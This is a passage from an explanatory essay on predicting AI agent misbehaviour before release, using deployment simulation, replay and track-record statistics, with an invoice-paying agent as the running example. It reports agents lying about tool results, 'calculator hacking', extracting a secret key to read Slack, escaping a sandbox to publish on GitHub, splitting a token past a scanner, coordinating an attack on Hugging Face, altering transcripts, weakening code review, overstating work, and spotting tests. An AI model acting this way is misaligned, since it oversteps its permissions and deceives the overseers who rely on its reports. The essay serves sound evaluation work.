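5. After release, researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If $X$ is the new model and $Y$ the old one, the forecast for a category of misbehaviour $c$ is

$$\hat{r}_c(X) = r_c(X \to Y)$$

where $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the rate at which $X$ commits $c$ when it continues conversations that people had with $Y$.

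Ordinary users' conversations supply the situations to test, so evaluators don't have to imagine in advance what might go wrong. The simulated conversations also give the model few signs that it is being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%). The rate for conventional tests was at least 98.9%.

The fifth step is unusual among safety tests because it can show that the forecast was wrong, but it can't reveal errors in the grader. If the grader misses some kind of deception both before and after release, the predicted and measured rates will both be too low, and the forecast will still look accurate.

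### The study of four GPT-5 releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered content the model should not write or encourage, such as hate speech or help with violence. The other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

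The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, software that calls the model directly, coding agents and any conversation with a file attached, so it would have missed most of what an invoice agent does.

The researchers compared the simulation with the "Challenging Prompts" that OpenAI already used in its safety reports, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They compared the two methods in nine categories over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 cases, the real rate of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right about the direction in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

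The lead is real but needs some qualification. Nine of the 13 cases came from releases that the researchers analysed in hindsight. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed any prompts, so the test predicted no change. Nobody knows before release which categories will change by a factor of 1.5, so a developer can't tell which new forecasts belong to the group where the method does best.

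The estimated rates in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were usually close to the real ones, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

### Where the forecasts failed

GPT-5.4 was the strictest test, because the researchers fixed their final forecasts before looking at the outcomes. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

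| Category | Old model's real rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have produced a forecast that was wrong by a factor of about three.

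Williams and colleagues had registered the prediction that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the old model's rates would stay the same, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score gives most weight to common kinds of misbehaviour, so a few categories determined the result. The simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and its worse forecast for calculator hacking made the average worse overall.

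Part of the explanation is that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes "no change" a good guess. The simulation came closer than that guess in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers improved their software and filed new forecasts, still without having seen the outcomes. They later found that they had copied one of the old model's rates as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting the error made the comparison worse for their method. The simulation did beat rate estimates based on the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat that as confirmation because they had also corrected those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

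The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. This is encouraging because the old model's conversations contained no examples of it to copy. But the researchers ran the audit in hindsight, and calculator hacking was fairly common, which made it easier to find.

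### Why the largest errors occurred

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate had to come from the environment or from chance. They also compared GPT-5.4's behavior on its own conversations with its behavior on GPT-5.2's, to isolate the effect of the change in what people asked.

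The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Tools cause much of the difficulty. A model that only writes text can be tested with the conversation alone, but a model that searches the web also reacts to the search results, and the page it would have found last month may have changed or disappeared. If a simulated browser fails more or less often than the real one, the model has more or fewer occasions to invent a result. Calculator hacking is a way of using the browser, so this kind of error could easily affect its forecast.

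The researchers suspect that the main cause in this study was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this, but they regard tools that depend on a changing outside world as the more fundamental problem.

OpenAI later adjusted its practice. The forecasts in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compare the new model in simulation with the old model in simulation, so that errors common to both cancel out. OpenAI also acknowledges there that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, a step meant to test the method's accuracy, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

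OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned of "significant biases" in some of its forecasts. It reported a rise in fabricated facts but suggested that removing personal details from conversations might be causing false alarms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to investigate a flawed test must assume the worst until it has investigated. The rule is sensible for buyers too, at least for the categories that matter to them.

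### Extending the method to coding agents

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its actions change the systems it uses. If the unreleased model could use live systems during the simulation, it could cause the harm the developer was trying to forecast. But if it had no working tools, the developer would learn little from its behaviour.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model write the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used a coding agent. The simulating model could consult:

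- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only versions of network services

To measure realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

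OpenAI has since applied this method to three releases. GPT-5.5 looked slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, but almost entirely in minor ways. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use, which is the best evidence so far that it works for agents.

The third case is GPT-6 Astra. On 54,218 matched tasks, it received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

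The Astra simulation imitated real work less convincingly. Simulated continuations passed as real 42.6% of the time, though the judge was a newer model. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original sessions came from several other models, so Astra might be more likely than they are to suspect a test in any setting. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that failing tools and unexpectedly changed files can prompt such suspicion, and an imperfect simulation could easily produce more of both.

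The flags also depend on the monitor. To test how the monitor handles unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed each category in turn from its instructions. The monitor still detected 95% of the severe cases, but it rated fewer than half of them as severe. A count of severe flags could therefore miss much of the new misbehaviour.

### Agents that act for hours

These simulations replace only the last turn of a session, meaning everything the agent does after the user's latest message. For a coding agent, that turn may include many commands, but the old model did all the work before it. If the new model tends to get into trouble through its own decisions over several hours, the simulation starts it from a position it might never have reached.

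OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this kind in an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The model was told to post the results of one experiment only to Slack. Instead, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the enclosure meant to keep it off outside systems, and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up in that situation. In another session, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so it split the token into two pieces and reassembled them later.

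Limited use under monitoring revealed these problems, which OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI doesn't say whether those tests included a deployment simulation, but a simulation would have had difficulty detecting them anyway. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is a less useful guide to tool responses once the new model departs from what the old one did. No earlier session would have shown how the sandbox responds to an hour of probing, because no earlier model had tried it.

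OpenAI later used replay to test new safeguards in the situations where the model had misbehaved. It cautions that the model may not repeat the misbehaviour in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. The published results therefore support forecasts of an agent's next stretch of work after an instruction, but provide little evidence about a whole day of work without one.

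### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators cannot access OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public replacement called WildChat. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and published the conversations with the users' consent. Many of the conversations are short, and 3% contain only a greeting.

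Forecasts from about 100,000 of the old conversations were better than one might expect. For three GPT-5 models, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better on a category, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on these conversations at roughly its real rate. But individual errors could be large. Across five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 could mean a real rate of 1 or 100 in 100,000.

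Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. In the Williams study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. The grader's judgments of whether a model had concealed its uncertainty worsened most.

Public data did much worse on the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misreporting what a task achieved. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this, because the paper also reports an average error of only 3.6 times for misalignment as a whole, and these six make up most of the misalignment categories. Still, an outsider assessing an agent has reason to distrust a forecast based on old chats.

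Evaluators can also use public data to compare vendors. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in synthetic scenarios, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. An OpenAI model was judging its competitors, though a second OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the methods agree because ordinary chats reveal something about serious misconduct or because both mainly measure everyday faults such as overconfidence.

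An outsider still can't complete the fifth step. We know how accurate the WildChat forecasts were only because OpenAI compared them with its private logs. An evaluator who uses the same data to forecast another developer's model can't check the forecast unless that developer agrees to compare it with its own logs.

### A forecast instead of a record

Deployment simulation comes closer to giving a new model a work history than any invented scenario does. The tasks are real, nobody chose them to make the model fail, and they include situations that no tester would have thought of. For a model that has just been released, it probably gives the best available estimate of how often common faults will occur.

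The forecast still only covers how the new model would handle its predecessor's work. In a real record, the agent has to deal with the results of its own actions. A supplier answers its question, a mistake from Monday affects Thursday's payment, and people learn what it will let through. The simulation ends after the model's first reply. OpenAI found no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but the experiments were preliminary, and an agent's later work depends much more on its earlier actions than later turns in a chat usually depend on earlier ones.

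The method builds a track record for the developer as a forecaster. If a vendor has published its forecasts and the observed rates for five releases, customers can use them to judge how far to trust the sixth forecast. The invoice company should ask for the forecasts and the observed rates, and for the largest errors as well as the median.

### Replaying last year's invoices

The invoice company can do something similar with its own files, without the vendor's logs. Suppose last year an older agent proposed payments and a clerk approved or corrected each one. The company now wants to know whether a new version could pay invoices of up to $500 without a clerk's review.

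The company would restore the supplier file, purchase orders and emails as they stood on the day each invoice arrived, and remove everything written later, including the clerk's correction. The new agent would then process the invoice with its real instructions and tools, but with a dummy payment system that records the payments the agent tries to make. Unlike OpenAI, which had to rely on a grader's opinion, the company already knows the right answer for most invoices.

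It should run the old agent through the same replay. Suppose 60 of the old agent's 200,000 proposals last year were wrong, but it makes only 40 wrong payments in the replay. The replay is evidently easier than the real job, perhaps because the dummy system never times out. If the new agent makes 20 wrong payments, a better forecast of its real number is

$$20 \times \frac{60}{40} = 30$$

The company tolerates 20 wrong payments a year under the $500 cap. The uncorrected replay forecast puts the new agent exactly at that limit, but the corrected forecast exceeds it by half. The correction assumes that the replay misses the same share of both agents' mistakes, which may not be true if they use the tools differently.

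The replay would miss some failures. Fraudsters wrote last year's forgeries to get past last year's agent and clerk, and they will write new ones once they learn how the new agent reacts. Any fraud that nobody discovered is recorded as a correct payment, so the replay would count paying it again as correct and refusing it as an error.

The replay also can't show much of what would happen after the new agent does something the old one didn't. If the new agent questions an invoice that the old agent paid, the files contain no reply from the supplier, so the company would have to invent one or stop the replay there. To catch faults that depend on memory, the company could run the invoices in order and let the agent keep its notes, but the emails in the files would still be replies to the old agent's messages.

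Changes to bank details are the hardest case. If clerks made all of them last year, the files contain no examples of an agent attempting one. The company can add forged requests, but it has to guess how often real ones will arrive and how convincing they will be.

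## How much a clean record proves

A replay forecasts how an agent will behave, whereas a track record shows what it did on real tasks. Suppose the invoice agent handles its first 3,000 invoices without a failure. It may be very reliable, or the company may have been lucky. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 invoices would still have a 22% chance of producing this record.

### The rule of three

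Suppose the agent fails at each task with probability $p$, and the result of one task doesn't affect the next. The chance of $n$ tasks without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. To find out how bad the agent could be, the company looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

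$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, a clean record of $n$ tasks would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound. To support a tolerated rate of $p$, the company therefore needs about $3/p$ clean runs:

| Action | Tolerated failure rate | Clean runs needed | Calendar time at 200,000 invoices a year |
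|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a ledger entry | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 5 days |
| Pay an invoice, with harm capped at $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 55 days |
| Pay an invoice, no cap | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 18 months |
| Change bank details | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 150 years |

A good agent can easily miss this standard through bad luck. An agent that fails half as often as the company tolerates has only a 22% chance of completing the required runs without a failure. Even an agent that fails at a tenth of the tolerated rate has only a 74% chance.

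If the agent fails once, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the company would need about 4,700 drafts in total instead of 3,000. It shouldn't restart the count from zero after a failure, because if it kept doing so, an agent that fails at twice the rate tolerated for drafts would, on average, produce 3,000 clean drafts in a row within about a year and be approved.

### The chance of a clean year

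The rule of three limits the failure rate, but the company may also want to know how likely the agent is to get through next year without any failure. This requires a starting belief about the failure rate. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the agent starts work. After $n$ clean tasks, the chance of no failure in the next $m$ is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

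If an agent's clean record is as long as its planned deployment, the chance that the deployment will also be clean is about one half. For a one-year deployment, the chance is 13% after 55 clean days, 50% after one clean year, and 90% after nine clean years.

These figures are consistent with the table. A record of 30,000 clean payments supports a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the company could still make 20 wrong payments a year, which it tolerates under the $500 cap. For changes to bank details, the chance of having no failures at all is more useful, because a single failure is so costly.

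The uniform prior is pessimistic, since it assumes a 50% chance that the agent fails at more than half its tasks. A company that has already tested the agent could start from a better estimate by adding a number of imaginary clean runs to the real ones. If the tests counted as 100,000 clean invoices, the chance of a clean year after 55 clean days would rise from 13% to 39%. But someone would have to justify the 100,000, because most of the improvement comes from that number rather than from the record.

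### What testing cannot establish

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft systems allowed one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They found the same even odds for running time as for tasks. If a system has run for some period without failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect it to have a 50% chance of lasting that long again. Showing that a system will probably last another billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of operation without failure.

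When testing is too short to establish the required reliability, prior belief has to supply the remaining confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want a median time to failure of a million hours but will run the software for only a thousand. To conclude that the software meets the target, they practically have to believe it does before they start. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other grounds for confidence, including a developer's past successes, mathematical proofs and several versions of a program checking each other. They concluded that combining these with testing helps, but falls far short of what systems that need such high reliability require. Better statistics wouldn't solve the problem, because there isn't enough evidence.

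One solution is to design the system so that the software doesn't have to be that reliable. Guidance for the British nuclear industry did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which is also the tolerated rate for payments under the $500 cap. A company that adopted the same limit on assumed reliability would never let an agent change bank details without a separate check, however long the agent's record.

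*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show this with 95% confidence, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If some deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles.

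Real driving has now produced a record of about that length. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A count of 3 is small, but its 95% upper confidence bound is about 8, still far below 58.

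Waymo could show this because it compared its cars with human drivers on events that happen often enough to measure. The record is much less informative about deaths, and Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also object that the benchmark compares new cars with expensive sensors to an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking.

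The invoice company could make a similar comparison with its clerks' error rate. But all of Waymo's miles come from cars that already had no human driver, so this record couldn't have supported the original decision to remove the driver. Likewise, the invoice company can't have a record of unsupervised payments until it has allowed some.

### Failures that come together

All these calculations assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Suppose instead that failures depend on the day, perhaps because a large supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent misreads every invoice until somebody notices. A 55-day record then contains only about 38 working days of evidence, however many invoices the agent handled. The company can conclude only that less than about 8% of working days are bad.

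Running more copies doesn't solve this. A hundred copies could get through 30,000 invoices in an afternoon, but only under that afternoon's conditions. Similarly, replaying last year's 200,000 invoices 150 times would give the company 30 million runs, but would still test only 200,000 different invoices.

Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which it meant to keep its agents isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had started communicating, and that about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

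As evidence about frequency, the attack is closer to one very large failure than to 700 separate failures in 1,200 trials. The 700 agents didn't decide independently, because many of them joined the attack after reading what the others were doing. The 1,200 were the agents that had joined a shared message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so the 58% that took part isn't the rate at which these models misbehave.

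Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Even if each agent had previously worked alone a thousand times without trouble, those runs would have been little evidence of what a group would do. A clean record from one invoice agent therefore doesn't show that a hundred of them will behave well when they share notes or can write comments in the same supplier file.

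Using different models to check each other reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for every version. Suppose 1% of forged invoices are very convincing, and two models each miss 10% of those and none of the rest. Each model then misses 1 forgery in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent across all forgeries, both would miss the same one once in a million. If their mistakes are independent only among the convincing forgeries, both miss 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

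### Different work

A system's failure rate depends on the kind of work it is doing. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one setting from tests in another. Waymo's results also vary between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so that increase may be due to chance, but the overall reduction of 68% would still have been a poor forecast for San Francisco.

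The difficulty of the tasks also matters. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes frequent misconduct by coding agents, but its author often gives them very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and lets them run alone for a long time. He expects this to make misconduct both more common and more visible than in typical use. Conversely, if a company builds up an agent's record on easy invoices and then gives it disputed ones, misconduct may be more common than the record suggests.

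Even when the work hasn't changed, most tasks may be irrelevant to the failure that matters. Suppose the agent handles 200,000 invoices in a year, 40 of them contain a forged notice of a new bank account, and it falls for none. An invoice with no forged notice can't show whether the agent resists one, so $n$ is 40, and the agent could still fall for as many as 1 forged notice in 13. Counting all 200,000 invoices would wrongly put that limit at 3 in 200,000. The company should count only the occasions when a given failure could have happened, even though this makes its record much shorter.

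### A different system

When the vendor replaces the model, the company's record is of a system it no longer uses. If this happens every three months, no version ever handles more than about 50,000 invoices. Even a perfect record of that length supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 17,000. Uncapped payments require a rate of 1 in 100,000, so no version could be approved to make them on its record alone.

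A small correction can have the same effect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm it could do. The only way to become confident that a repair hasn't introduced a fault is to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble. They also say that repairs bring diminishing returns, because testers find the frequent faults first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time. Any trial period would miss most of these faults, and a system can contain many of them.

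A vendor's earlier versions still provide some evidence about the next one. If its last eight versions were all good, setting $n=8$ and $m=1$ in the forward-looking formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be too. The remaining 10% chance of a bad version may be acceptable for drafting ledger entries, but it is far too high for handling bank details. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of calculation optimistic because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between programs.

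### Failures that nobody noticed

A clean record contains no known failures, which isn't the same as no failures. If the company detects a share $d$ of them, detected failures occur at a rate of $d \times p$, and the rule of three becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{d \times n}$$

Suppose a clerk checks a random 10% of payments and recognises every wrong one. If the clerk finds no failures after 30,000 payments, the company has support for a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. It would need 300,000 payments without a failure found to support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The company can estimate $d$, the share of wrong payments that its checks find, by planting some wrong payments in the records and counting how many the usual checks find.

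Delays in discovering errors also shorten the usable record. If suppliers take 45 days to ask about a missing payment, only the first 10 days of a 55-day record are old enough to count, which leaves about 5,500 invoices instead of 30,000.

If checks find half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate only doubles. But that average can hide a kind of failure that the checks never find. They might find every duplicate payment but no payments to fictitious suppliers. In that case, the record puts no bound on the rate of payments to fictitious suppliers, however long it gets.

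The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard complete detection can be, even for experts with unusually good access. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although all the alterations they saw were small. Some of the activity was missing from their data, and the volume of material made them rely heavily on analysis by AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents that attack another company are not typical, so the 7% figure doesn't apply to ordinary invoice work. But the altered transcripts are a good reason for the company to keep its payment log where the agent can't change it, and to compare the log with the bank's statement.

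### An agent that can tell when someone is watching

If a clerk approved every payment, the record shows how the agent performs with a clerk. If the agent can tell when its work won't be reviewed, and behaves differently then, the record puts no limit on its failure rate when unwatched. This is the same problem as concealment during tests. But even an agent that behaves the same way unwatched could fail more often without the clerk, who might have been answering suppliers' questions and fixing bad purchase orders, preventing mistakes that nobody counted.

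The company can reduce this problem by auditing randomly chosen payments after they are made, so that the agent has no information about which ones a clerk will check. It can also compare the failure rate on payments that needed approval with the rate on payments that didn't, though this takes many payments. If neither group contains a failure, the company learns only an upper limit on each rate, and the limit is looser for the smaller group.

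### Two records of coding agents

OpenAI monitored its staff's coding agents for five months and reported no cases in its highest severity category. But a 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions found two kinds of severe misconduct. In 1.9% of sessions, the agent weakened or avoided a check on its own work, for example by merging code without the required review. In 1.8%, it seriously overstated what it had achieved.

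Both could be accurate, because "severe" means something different in each. The study counted conduct as severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant, such as inventing a test result. An agent that claims to have run tests it never ran could easily meet that standard without being among the worst cases a developer's monitor might find.

The number of sessions would be the natural $n$ for OpenAI's record. If a developer monitored a million independent sessions and found nothing, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the rate. But OpenAI's sessions probably came from more than one model, since the company moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months. The monitor's ratings may also partly explain a count of zero in the top category, since one of OpenAI's monitors often underrated unfamiliar kinds of severe misbehaviour.

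The record also covers only agents that helped OpenAI's staff write software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. This five-month record is good evidence that extreme misconduct was rare in OpenAI's own coding work under monitoring, but weak evidence about agents with other jobs.

Some of the 8,600 sessions came from the researchers' own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, who aren't a random sample of users. The researchers used an AI judge to assess the transcripts and a model from another AI developer to challenge each finding of severe misconduct. They also checked samples by hand, but often couldn't tell from a transcript how much a skipped test mattered. Lies by omission were particularly hard to spot, so the true rate could be higher.

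One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of avoiding checks. Without that user, the rate would be roughly 1%, so the headline figure is arguably too high. But that user's sessions may have contained so many cases because they had explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions had no review for the agent to avoid. For a company that gives its agent explicit rules about approvals, that user's sessions may be the most relevant in the data.

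The study also shows that one person's good experience proves little. When 2% of sessions include a severe case, a developer has a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 sessions, even if they would notice every one. Thousands of developers use these agents, so hundreds of them could truthfully report a clean record.

### Near misses and minor faults

When serious failures are too rare to count, a company can count less serious events instead. A near miss is a failure that would have caused harm if something hadn't stopped it. Suppose the agent makes no wrong payments in 30,000 invoices, but the payment system blocks 60 that it tried to make. If about 1 in 20 such attempts would normally get past the payment system, the expected number of wrong payments is

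$$60 \times \frac{1}{20} = 3$$

or 1 in 10,000 invoices. This is exactly the tolerated rate under the $500 cap, so the agent has no margin, although its record of completed payments is perfect. Without the near misses, the company could say only that the rate was somewhere between zero and 1 in 10,000.

Sixty events are also enough for a reasonable estimate. Kalra and Paddock's method estimates the rate of attempts to within about 25% from 60 events, and to within 20% from 96. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the figure of 1 in 20. The company can test that figure directly by sending wrong payments through a copy of the payment system.

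Near misses also show when a clean record depends on a safeguard. If a clerk stopped those 60 payments, all 60 would have gone through without the clerk. Before removing an agent's supervisor, the company should therefore judge the agent by what it tried to do rather than by what happened.

Minor faults are a less reliable guide because they may have different causes from serious ones. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but 95% fewer serious ones. Someone who assumed that both rates would fall by the same proportion would have predicted more than three times as many serious crashes as there were. That prediction overestimated the risk, but the same assumption could also underestimate it. An update that halves the agent's typing errors might leave it just as easy to fool with a forged notice, or easier if the update also made it give more priority to clearing the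 queue.

A low count of minor faults can also mean that nobody is recording them. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, who studies driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. If a company rewards a vendor for reporting few faults, the number of reports may fall even if the number of faults doesn't.

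The most useful minor events are early steps towards the serious failure. For bank details, these would include cases where the agent accepted a forged notice but a phone call to the supplier stopped the change. Ten such cases in a year would be a strong reason to keep making the calls, even if the agent had never diverted a payment.

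## Weighing the evidence and deciding

The invoice company may now have test results, a forecast from replaying last year's invoices, and a record of real work. These can easily conflict, and someone has to decide whether together they justify the access requested. A written procedure makes that decision easier to check afterwards and harder to skew towards an answer someone already wants.

### Writing the request before seeing the results

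For permission to pay small invoices, the company's form might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access requested | Pay invoices of up to $500 to existing suppliers, with nobody approving each payment |
| Configuration | A named model version with fixed instructions and tools, and memory wiped after each batch |
| Tier | $500 of harm per failure, so a tolerated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 |
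| Claim to be shown | On this company's invoices, this configuration makes at most 1 wrong payment in 10,000 |
| Evidence | Tests with forged invoices and threatening suppliers, a replay of last year's invoices, a supervised record, and the vendor's results on disposition and evaluation awareness |
| What would defeat the claim | The agent splits a payment to get round the cap, pays more than 10 in 1,000 doubtful invoices under pressure, or turns out to be running on a different model |
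| Who signs | The finance director, after an internal auditor has written the case against approval |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at any major change to the configuration |

The company should complete the form before testing starts. A manager who already knows that the agent paid 12 of 1,000 doubtful invoices can easily argue that 15 would be acceptable. Writing down what would defeat the claim also makes it harder to explain away each bad result.

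The head of accounts payable would probably make the request, because the agent would save that department money, and for the same reason someone else should sign it.

### Autonomy cases and certificates

The form is an outline of what engineers call a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems write such cases, and noted that these could also inform decisions about using a model internally.

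Feng and colleagues adapt the idea to autonomy. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests. If the results matched the case, it would issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Otherwise the developer would have to revise the agent or the case. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, although a minor change might go through a faster review.

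Such a certificate would be most useful for agents that are supposed to ask permission. A certificate for the approver level gives the company some assurance that the agent will stop and ask a clerk before a consequential payment. But the observer level is the highest, so every agent behaves "at most" at that level, and a certificate for it would provide no evidence about whether the agent pays forged invoices.

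Feng and colleagues suggest including the autonomy case in a safety case. The safety argument matters most when deciding whether to allow unsupervised access. The invoice company needs an autonomy case in a broader sense: a written argument, with evidence, that this configuration is safe enough at this level of autonomy in this setting.

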